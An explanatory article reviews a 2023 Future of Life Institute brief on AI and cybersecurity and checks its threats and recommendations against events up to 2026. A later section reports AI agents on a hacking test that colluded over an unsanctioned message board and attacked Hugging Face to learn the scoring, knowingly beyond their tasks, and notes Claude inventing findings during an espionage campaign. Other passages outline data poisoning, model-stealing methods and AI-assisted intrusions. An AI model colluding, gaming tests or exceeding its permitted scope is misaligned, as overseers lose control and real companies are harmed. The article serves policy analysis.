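# The Future of Life Institute's Policy Paper "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" (2023)

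## What is the paper, and why was it written?

Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a policy brief about how AI could make cyberattacks worse and cyber defences less reliable. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, published it on 10 October 2023. The brief describes four threats and makes six recommendations to the US federal government. It is six pages long, including a cover and a page about FLI.

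FLI released the text in two versions. The PDF credits Chaudhry, a US policy specialist at FLI, and Klein. The web version, *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023), lists only the institute as author, so later citations may credit either Chaudhry and Klein or FLI. On the web page, FLI addresses the recommendations to the federal government. Chaudhry and Klein assume readers who work in or around it, as they never spell out CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian agency for cyber defence), SRMA (the federal agencies responsible for particular infrastructure sectors) or SLTT (state, local, tribal and territorial governments).

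### What the paper contains

The paper opens with a "domain definition" of cybersecurity, broad enough to cover attacking computer systems as well as protecting them. A "problem definition" follows. AI, Chaudhry and Klein argue there, makes harmful software easier to develop and lets attackers automate their work. It also helps them with zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when someone first exploits it. They also expected AI systems to begin hacking on their own initiative "in the near-term". Then come the four threats:

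1. Attackers use AI against critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and finance.
2. Attackers use AI to manipulate people in important positions. The main method is spear-phishing: a deceptive message written for one chosen person, to obtain information, access or an action.
3. Foreign states or criminals steal the most advanced AI systems from the companies that build them. What they would want most is the model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model.
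4. Defenders build opaque, unreliable AI into their own security systems. Attackers could then use data poisoning, which is tampering with the data an AI system is trained on so that it later misbehaves.

The six recommendations, in the paper's order, are these:

1. Set minimum cybersecurity requirements for "advanced AI developers", the paper's phrase for the few companies building the most capable AI systems. The requirements would include red-teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs attack it deliberately.
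2. Deal explicitly with AI-enabled attacks in national cyber strategies.
3. Set minimum standards for AI that goes into cybersecurity systems and critical infrastructure.
4. Make advanced AI developers register large training runs and "know their customers". A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and a large one needs great amounts of computing power. Know Your Customer (KYC) is a duty, borrowed from banking, to verify who is buying a service.
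5. Introduce licensure, a rule that a developer may deploy an advanced system only with official permission, here dependent on an independent audit.
6. Impose strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without any need to prove negligence, when these systems cause or facilitate harm.

Chaudhry and Klein call the first half of the recommendations, on developer security, national strategies and technical standards, "targeted first steps". They present the second half, on registration, licensure and liability, as broader regulation of advanced AI, needed against cyber risks "among many other risks". These measures would reach well beyond cybersecurity, so someone who accepts the whole threat analysis could still object that they are too broad for the purpose.

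Chaudhry and Klein propose a specific remedy for the theft of model weights, but none of their recommendations deals specifically with the manipulation of officials. They also don't specify the size of a "large" training run, a numerical threshold for an advanced developer, or the agency that would issue licences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that now evaluates commercial AI models, did not exist in October 2023.

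### Why October 2023

Chaudhry and Klein do not explain the timing, but FLI's activities that year and the state of federal policy largely explain it.

FLI was already an established voice on AI risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), it convened the first major conference on AI safety, in Puerto Rico in 2015, and published the Asilomar AI Principles, early guidelines for governing AI, in 2017. It became much more widely known in March 2023 with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people had signed it by the time the six months ran out, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). FLI posted that follow-up, under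 a headline calling for regulation, on 21 September, 19 days before the cyber paper came out. The paper's broader recommendations describe concretely what such regulation might be.

The paper also points to a specific gap in federal policy. In March 2023, the Biden administration warned in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that AI systems "can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators" and were adding to the complexity and risk of important technology. In July, it published the *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023), which lists more than 65 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a deadline. Chaudhry and Klein object that AI "goes completely unmentioned" in the plan. The plan's summary list is consistent with their objection, since none of its initiative titles refers to AI.

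"Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" then recommends adding AI risks to three initiatives in the July plan: the Defense Department's cyber strategy, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, and a joint task force led by the FBI that investigates and disrupts hackers. The White House had told the Defense Department to publish an updated strategy, CISA to update the response plan, and the FBI to strengthen the task force, but the July plan's descriptions of these initiatives don't mention AI. The recommendation was practical for the response plan and the task force. CISA had until the end of 2024 and the FBI until September 2025, so officials would only have had to add AI to work they were already due to do. It came too late for the Defense Department's strategy, because the department had released a public summary of the new version on 12 September 2023, four weeks before the paper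 appeared.

The contrast between the two White House documents is a little weaker than it looks, though. The strategy passage that Chaudhry and Klein quote in a footnote is about organisations layering new technology, including AI, onto brittle systems. That is close to their fourth threat, unreliable AI inside important systems, but it does not describe attackers using AI, which they wanted the national strategies to focus on. So the White House had recognised one kind of cyber risk from AI, and Chaudhry and Klein asked it to plan for another as well.

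In June 2023 Kemba Walden, the acting national cyber director, told an audience in Washington that the strategy's provisions on data privacy and security could help keep generative AI responsible, as reported in Nextgov's *White House cyber strategy can help mitigate AI dangers, official says* (2023). On that view, general security rules already covered AI, but Chaudhry and Klein wanted AI mentioned by name.

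President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 20 days after the paper appeared. Among other things, the order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government how they protect their model weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. An order of that scope takes months to draft, so the timing does not suggest that the paper influenced it. FLI probably published while the administration was already preparing to act.

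### The "AI convergence" series

The cyber paper was the first of three briefs by the same two people, with matching subtitles and a shared layout. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) and *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed. The Future of Life Institute groups the three under the heading "AI convergence". On its *AI Convergence* page, the institute argues that AI amplifies the dangers of other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that policymakers go wrong when they study each technology in isolation.

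| Subject | Published | Threats | Recommendations specific to the subject | General AI regulation requested | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 10 October 2023 | 4 | 3 | Training-run registration and KYC; auditing and licensure; strict liability | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 14 November 2023 | 4 | 6 | Auditing and licensing, in a closing paragraph | 7 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 27 February 2024 | 2 | 6 | Training-run registration and KYC; strict liability | 21 |

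All three briefs discuss cyberattacks. In the nuclear brief, Chaudhry and Klein list cyberattacks on arsenals and command systems as a separate threat. In the chemical and biological brief, they worry about attackers hacking laboratories and water treatment plants to cause a harmful release.

The general recommendations vary more across the series than one would expect. The nuclear brief's closing paragraph calls for auditing and licensing of advanced civilian systems, on the grounds that rules confined to nuclear matters cannot contain risks such as AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks. The brief has no registration, KYC or liability proposal for AI developers.

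The chemical and biological brief repeats the cyber paper's items on registration, KYC and liability almost word for word, replacing "cyber-risk" with "bio-risk". Chaudhry and Klein also kept the statement that the government "lacks a mechanism" for tracking the development of advanced AI, although the executive order they cite in the same document had already imposed some reporting duties.

That brief has no separate item on licensing. It recommends minimum audits of general-purpose systems before launch but does not mention official permission to deploy them. FLI probably wasn't backing away from licensing, because it had again asked for licensure before deployment in its response to CISA eight days earlier. The item more likely dropped out when FLI adapted the list to a new subject.

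### How well the paper supports its claims

The paper's sourcing is thin. Four of its six footnotes cite government documents that the recommendations build on: the March 2023 strategy, two executive orders on cybersecurity from 2013 and 2017, and a 2018 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Only the other two cite evidence about AI-enabled attacks: a 2021 review article on AI and cyber threats in digitised industry, and a *Washington Post* report from May 2023. Both are attached to the same sentence, which begins "Numerous reports".

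None of the four threat descriptions has a footnote. Chaudhry and Klein state without a source that several AI systems have already had some success in exploiting weaknesses in infrastructure, that AI considerably lowers the skill an attacker needs, and that language models have proved effective at phishing. The review article offers little support for the phishing claim, since it came out the year before ChatGPT. In the nuclear brief, Chaudhry and Klein cite their own earlier cyber paper for the claim that AI has rapidly expanded the capacity for cyberattacks.

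The brief could have cited more sources, though its claims may be true without them, and four pages for busy officials don't need as many citations as a journal article. The chemical and biological brief has 21 footnotes, including one that cites a news report for a similar claim about phishing. The Future of Life Institute also seems to have noticed the gap, since it added a reference to a Department of Homeland Security threat assessment when it reused the passage on infrastructure in its response to CISA.

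The paper's weakest evidence supports one of its most important claims, that AI companies are poorly defended against theft. Chaudhry and Klein write that "in a straw poll, a majority of top cybersecurity experts" expressed concern that the leading labs were ill-equipped to protect their technology. They do not say who ran the poll, when, how many people answered or what the question was. The sentence has no footnote or link, and searches turn up no published poll that fits the description. Straw polls are informal, so the results may never have been published, but readers can learn little from "a majority" without knowing how many people answered.

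The closest survey published before the paper is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for which researchers asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society what the labs should do, and 51 responded. It did not cover whether the labs could keep out a determined thief, which is a question for a different set of experts.

Some people with inside knowledge shared the concern, including Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic until 2022. In a February 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he gave his "informed guess" that most labs were between levels 2 and 3 on a five-level scale, where level 3 keeps out fairly well-resourced criminals and level 5 keeps out the most capable states. This is one person's estimate, made four months after the paper, but it is more useful than the straw poll because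 it comes from a named person who used a scale and said how confident he was.

FLI dropped the poll from its February 2024 response to CISA. It kept the rest of the sentence nearly intact but attributed the concern to "several top cybersecurity experts", again without naming them.

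## What threats does the paper describe, and have they appeared?

Much of what Chaudhry and Klein described has begun to happen, usually in a milder form than their worst cases. Attackers now use AI against water utilities and government agencies, and impostors have used AI-generated voices to imitate senior officials. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company without anyone telling them to. There is still no well-documented case of the paper's most serious outcomes, such as a citywide blackout.

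### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure increasingly depends on computers that outsiders can reach over a network. Chaudhry and Klein argue that AI lowers the skill needed to attack these computers. More people can then try, including groups without state backing, and the number of attempts rises. When an attack succeeds, the damage may last while the operator works to patch the flaw.

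Controlled tests support the claim about skill. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model completed 16. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

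The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the office part of the network and never really attempted the industrial part. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too.

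These simulated networks were easy targets, though. The model started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, that used its coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent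 one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

This case supports the paper's point about the number of attempts better than its point about skill. The group was professional and well resourced, so it could presumably have done the same work without AI, though more slowly and with more people. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now run such campaigns, but this case doesn't show one doing so. The campaign was also espionage, and Anthropic reports no disruption of services.

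A case in Mexico comes closer to the unskilled attacker whom Chaudhry and Klein had in mind. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign that targeted nine government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them scripts written by AI. Once the intruder was inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linked to the industrial control systems as a valuable target and tried many passwords on it. All of them failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

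The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment, and Claude supplied that knowledge. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to write attack tools from days or weeks to hours. But the techniques were already public, and Dragos found that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

US agencies have reached a similar view about the skill attackers need. In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* warned that attackers were probing Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. PLCs are small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such scripts. They judged that the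 attackers were probably exploring systems and preparing for later disruption, and they reported no damage from the scripts.

Other attacks that summer did cause damage. Water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents from 27 July onwards, some involving flooding or a loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It also counted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems that attackers targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

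The FBI and EPA notice concerns controllers from a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, and does not mention AI, although Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) more or less connects the two stories. The attackers reached devices that were open to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, which people could do long before language models existed. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers of the kind water utilities use. AI could therefore plausibly have helped the attackers in July, but the test does not show that it did.

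Chaudhry and Klein were right about slow patching, but they emphasized zero-days more than these cases justify. The scripts aimed at Siemens controllers relied on known flaws and poor configuration, and the Mexican intruder tried to guess a password. Some utilities also run equipment so old that the manufacturer no longer issues patches.

The first threat has partly appeared. AI has lowered the skill and time an attack requires, and attackers are using it against infrastructure. No attack that depended on AI has been shown to cause large-scale damage.

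### Manipulation of important people

The second threat starts with ordinary phishing, which AI makes more convincing and easier to carry out in volume. Chaudhry and Klein expected attackers to target people in leadership positions, using cloned voices and blackmail as well as written messages. In their extreme case, someone tricks the leader of a rival country into a destructive "retaliatory" action.

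The first half of this has good experimental support. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Generic phishing messages got 12% of recipients to click a link. Messages that AI had researched and written on its own got 54%, the same as messages by human experts, and AI with some human help got 56%. So AI matched the experts without their labour, which is what the paper's argument about volume requires. However, the groups had only about 25 people each, and clicking a link doesn't mean someone would hand over a password. The study also doesn't show how a minister with a security staff would react.

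In mid-2025 an impostor tried the method on officials, using AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable reported by the *Washington Post* that July. The department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts. US officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

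The Rubio case is close to the extreme scenario, since the messages went to foreign ministers in the name of the top US diplomat. But the impostor apparently wasn't trying to provoke a conflict. There is no well-known case of AI deception leading one government to retaliate against another. Governments would have reasons to keep a near miss secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Overall, this threat has partly appeared, because the messages work and impostors are targeting officials, but there is no public record of serious harm to national security.

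### Theft from AI companies

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of developing the model and can retrain the copy to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons. Chaudhry and Klein also worried about the theft of other design information.

Thieves have taken design information. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Chaudhry and Klein could not have known about this breach, but it supports their concern better than the straw poll they cited. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding already had access, so stronger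 defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him.

Weights have leaked as well, though not in the way the paper describes. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of the French company's older models. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model, but such a theft might never be noticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

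Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the companies are protected now. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to keep most attackers, including organised criminals, away from its model weights, but said the new standard did not cover the most capable state programmes. That roughly fits Jeffrey Ladish's guess in 2024 that most companies could not yet keep such attackers out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that followed the attack on Hugging Face, though METR did not investigate the compromise. OpenAI said that on 19 July 2026 five of its agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026). The agents were already running inside the company, so the incident is weak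 evidence about how an outside thief would fare, but it suggests that internal barriers at a leading developer were weak in mid-2026.

The third threat, model theft, has also partly appeared. But several companies publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and someone who only wants a model without safeguards can start with one of those. Theft is therefore worth the trouble mainly when the secret model is much better.

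### Unreliable AI defences

The fourth threat comes from the defender's own tools. A security system may learn from past network activity which behaviour is normal and which is hostile. An attacker who can slip false examples into that data can teach the system to ignore a particular kind of intrusion, or to raise so many false alarms about harmless activity that staff stop trusting it. Chaudhry and Klein add that a system allowed to strike back could hit the wrong target. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the apparent source of an attack may belong to an ally.

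Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting about 250 malicious documents in the training data was enough to make language models of different sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This worked even on the largest model, which had learned from far more clean text than the smallest. The experiment induced a harmless fault in language models, so it does not show that anyone has poisoned a security product.

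AI defences have also failed without any poisoning. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber got malicious programs past Cylance, an antivirus product based on machine learning, by adding pieces of text from a video game that the product had learned to associate with safe programs. There is no prominent example of an AI defence counter-attacking in ways its operator didn't intend. The weaknesses are real, but there is less public evidence of serious harm than for the other threats, so it is generous to call this one "partly borne out".

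Chaudhry and Klein also claim that attackers can steal a security system's weights by querying it. Whether this is true depends on the model's size, but it is true for very simple models. For example, a detector might give each input *x* a probability *p* of being malicious, using the formula log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are the weights. If *x* has *d* features, an attacker can find every weight by making *d* + 1 well-chosen queries and solving the resulting *d* + 1 linear equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

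Attackers can extract much less from large language models. Such a model ends by multiplying a fairly short list of internal numbers by a large matrix, which gives a score for every possible next word or word fragment. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that enough of these scores reveal the length of the list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix itself. The researchers recovered this matrix, the final layer, from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The rest of the network stayed hidden, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

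People more often imitate a large model than steal its weights. They collect its answers to many questions and train their own model on them, a technique known as distillation. The new model may behave much like the original, but its weights are different and it usually lacks some of the original's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, the companies took something valuable but did not obtain Claude's weights. The distinction matters for policy because securing the servers that hold a model's weights does not stop paying customers from imitating it.

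### Did AI start hacking on its own initiative?

The paper predicted "autonomously-initiated hacking" in the near term because AI systems were gaining the freedom to break a goal into smaller tasks, and Chaudhry and Klein expected hacking to be among those tasks. The July 2026 incident fits this description, but Anthropic's espionage case does not, because people picked the targets.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. On 11 July agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and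 data, and about 700 eventually took part. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They carried on even though their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had asked these agents to hack only the targets in the test. The agents chose to attack a real company as a step towards a passing score, which is very close to the mechanism the paper describes. The forecast came true two years and nine months after publication. Chaudhry and Klein deserve more credit for the reasoning than for the timing, since they gave no date and "near-term" could have meant anything from a few months to several years.

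OpenAI had removed safeguards that normally restrict this kind of activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how often the versions sold to the public would do it.

The evidence for what happened is fairly strong. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in July, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the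 reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable, so the broad account is more reliable than any exact count.

This attack came from an AI company's own test, which none of the four threats quite covers. "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" describes AI companies as victims of theft, and the attackers in it are states, criminals or other outsiders. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

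### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The main objection to the paper's analysis is that it is one-sided. Chaudhry and Klein mention AI for cyber defence in a single neutral sentence and then list AI's dangers. They never discuss whether AI could find and fix flaws before attackers use them, even though the same skill serves both attack and defence.

That possibility is now well established. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI also helps after an attack. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. When it announced Mythos Preview, the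 company also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders need such models, but their word alone is not enough evidence because both companies sell them.

No single measurement shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall, and the answer probably depends on the kind of system. A large software company can use AI to find a flaw, fix it and send users the update within days. A small water utility may have no security staff, and it can't switch off the pumps to install a patch. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI makes it quicker to find. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Axios that attackers will keep the advantage as long as defence depends on "bureaucratic budget cycles". Attackers probably gain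 more in the short run against older infrastructure, which is the area Chaudhry and Klein put first.

Even there, defenders have remedies besides better AI. The agencies mostly advised water utilities to take controllers off the internet and use strong passwords, and in Monterrey a password was enough to stop Claude. Where defenders do need advanced models, rules that keep powerful AI away from attackers can also delay or block access for the people protecting hospitals and power grids. Chaudhry and Klein do not consider this drawback when they propose controls on who may use these systems.

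## What does the paper ask the US government to do, and what has been done?

As of December 2026, the US government has adopted none of the paper's regulatory proposals in the form Chaudhry and Klein wanted. Versions of some exist as voluntary programmes, state laws or instructions to federal agencies. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, came close to two of the proposals, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. No evidence links the paper to any of these measures.

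### Minimum security for AI developers

Chaudhry and Klein want advanced AI developers to meet minimum security requirements, as high-risk biological laboratories and the national nuclear laboratories do. The requirements would cover the number of security staff, red-team tests and outside evaluation. A mandate makes some sense, because a company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm. The thief may use the model against other people, so the company will probably spend too little on security if left to decide for itself.

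Biological laboratories are a better legal model for AI companies than the nuclear laboratories, because the Department of Energy owns most of the nuclear ones and can set their rules as the owner. A private laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, write a security plan, accept inspections and let the FBI screen the staff who handle the pathogens. Congress created those duties by statute, and imposing similar duties on AI companies would probably take a statute too.

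No federal rule of this kind exists for AI. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard. In June 2026 Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published rules, but each company chooses how strict those rules are.

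One objection is that an AI company can't lock its model away as if it were a virus, because the model runs on thousands of machines for customers, and the company's researchers work with the weights every day. Detailed rules would also go out of date, and the number of security staff is a poor measure of whether an intruder would succeed. The staffing requirement is probably a mistake, but the outside tests make sense. A regulator could specify the kind of attacker a company must keep out, as on the five-level scale Jeffrey Ladish used, hire a team to try to break in, and let the company decide how to meet the standard.

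### AI in national cyber plans

The second request is the easiest to meet. Chaudhry and Klein want national cyber strategies and incident plans to explicitly address AI-enabled attacks, so that agencies prepare for them and know who is responsible.

The administration released the current national strategy on 6 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a seven-page framework that includes faster adoption of AI for defending networks. The paper instead emphasizes attackers' use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy.

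Trump's executive orders are more specific than the strategy. In June 2025 he told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence to include flaws in AI software in their existing processes for tracking and responding to vulnerabilities. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, and companies that choose to join, can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

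The incident response plan is further behind. CISA released only a draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), in December 2024, when the final plan was due. The comment period has since closed, but CISA does not appear to have published a final version.

The request is worth granting because it requires little, and a plan that gives a named agency a task and a deadline lets Congress see when the agency has failed. But it's also the request likely to achieve least on its own. Mentioning AI in a plan doesn't itself stop attacks, and the agencies may mainly lack people and money. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* points out that a second order in March gave CISA the job of training and assisting state and local governments, without a detailed plan for how it would manage with its "current limited capacity".

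### Standards for AI in defence and infrastructure

In their third request, Chaudhry and Klein ask that AI meet standards for transparency, predictability and robustness before critical industries use it for cybersecurity, and that infrastructure operators be held to binding security standards that account for AI-enabled attacks. The standards for AI are meant to prevent unreliable defences, while those for operators would make systems such as water plants harder to attack, whatever tools the attacker uses.

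Executive Order 14110 was a step in this direction. In it, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. He also told officials to take steps, within 240 days of the guidelines' publication, towards making suitable parts of them mandatory. The department published the guidelines in April 2024, so the deadline fell that December. Trump revoked the order a few weeks later, before any general mandate was in place.

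The remaining measures are mostly advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in December 2025 it issued a draft guide to applying its cybersecurity framework to AI. That same month, CISA and its partners published principles for using AI safely in industrial control systems. Homeland Security's 2024 framework for AI in infrastructure is also voluntary. CISA can issue binding operational directives, and Executive Order 14409 requires it to do so within 30 days, but these directives bind civilian federal agencies, not a city's water utility.

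Some sectors, including large electricity systems, have compulsory cybersecurity rules, though these were not written specifically to address AI. Adding such rules can be difficult. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and water industry groups sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it in the same week that Chaudhry and Klein published their paper.

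Binding standards could backfire if they kept useful tools away from the utilities that need them most. Nobody can fully predict how a large neural network will behave, so a strict test of predictability might exclude most modern AI. A sensible rule would depend on what the tool can do by itself. An AI that flags suspicious traffic for a person to check needs much less scrutiny than one that can close a valve or attack another computer. The paper's wording allows this distinction but does not make it.

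### Registering training runs and checking customers

Chaudhry and Klein want developers to register both when they acquire large amounts of computing power and when they use it for training, so that the government would know who is building powerful models before the models are finished. Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements would then make it harder for attackers to get access to the models.

Executive Order 14110 created something close to the registration half. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with their security measures and red-team results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. A rough formula for the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of words or word fragments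 in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments would just pass the threshold:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

The duty was to report, and developers did not need permission to start.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed a rule requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule applied KYC to people who rent computing power, but Chaudhry and Klein also wanted to know who has access to finished models. The department apparently never finalised the rule. It lost part of its basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, though the identity checks also rested on an order from Trump's first term.

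California and New York have since passed laws on advanced models, but neither requires developers to register each training run or check their customers. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

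These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state laws. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do this for three years.

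A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply before training begins, but it is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing, so a model below the threshold may be better at hacking than an older one above it. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, which is a more direct measure, but officials can run it only after the model has been built. A register also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models. A short register with little technical information would reduce that risk and still let officials look up whom to call.

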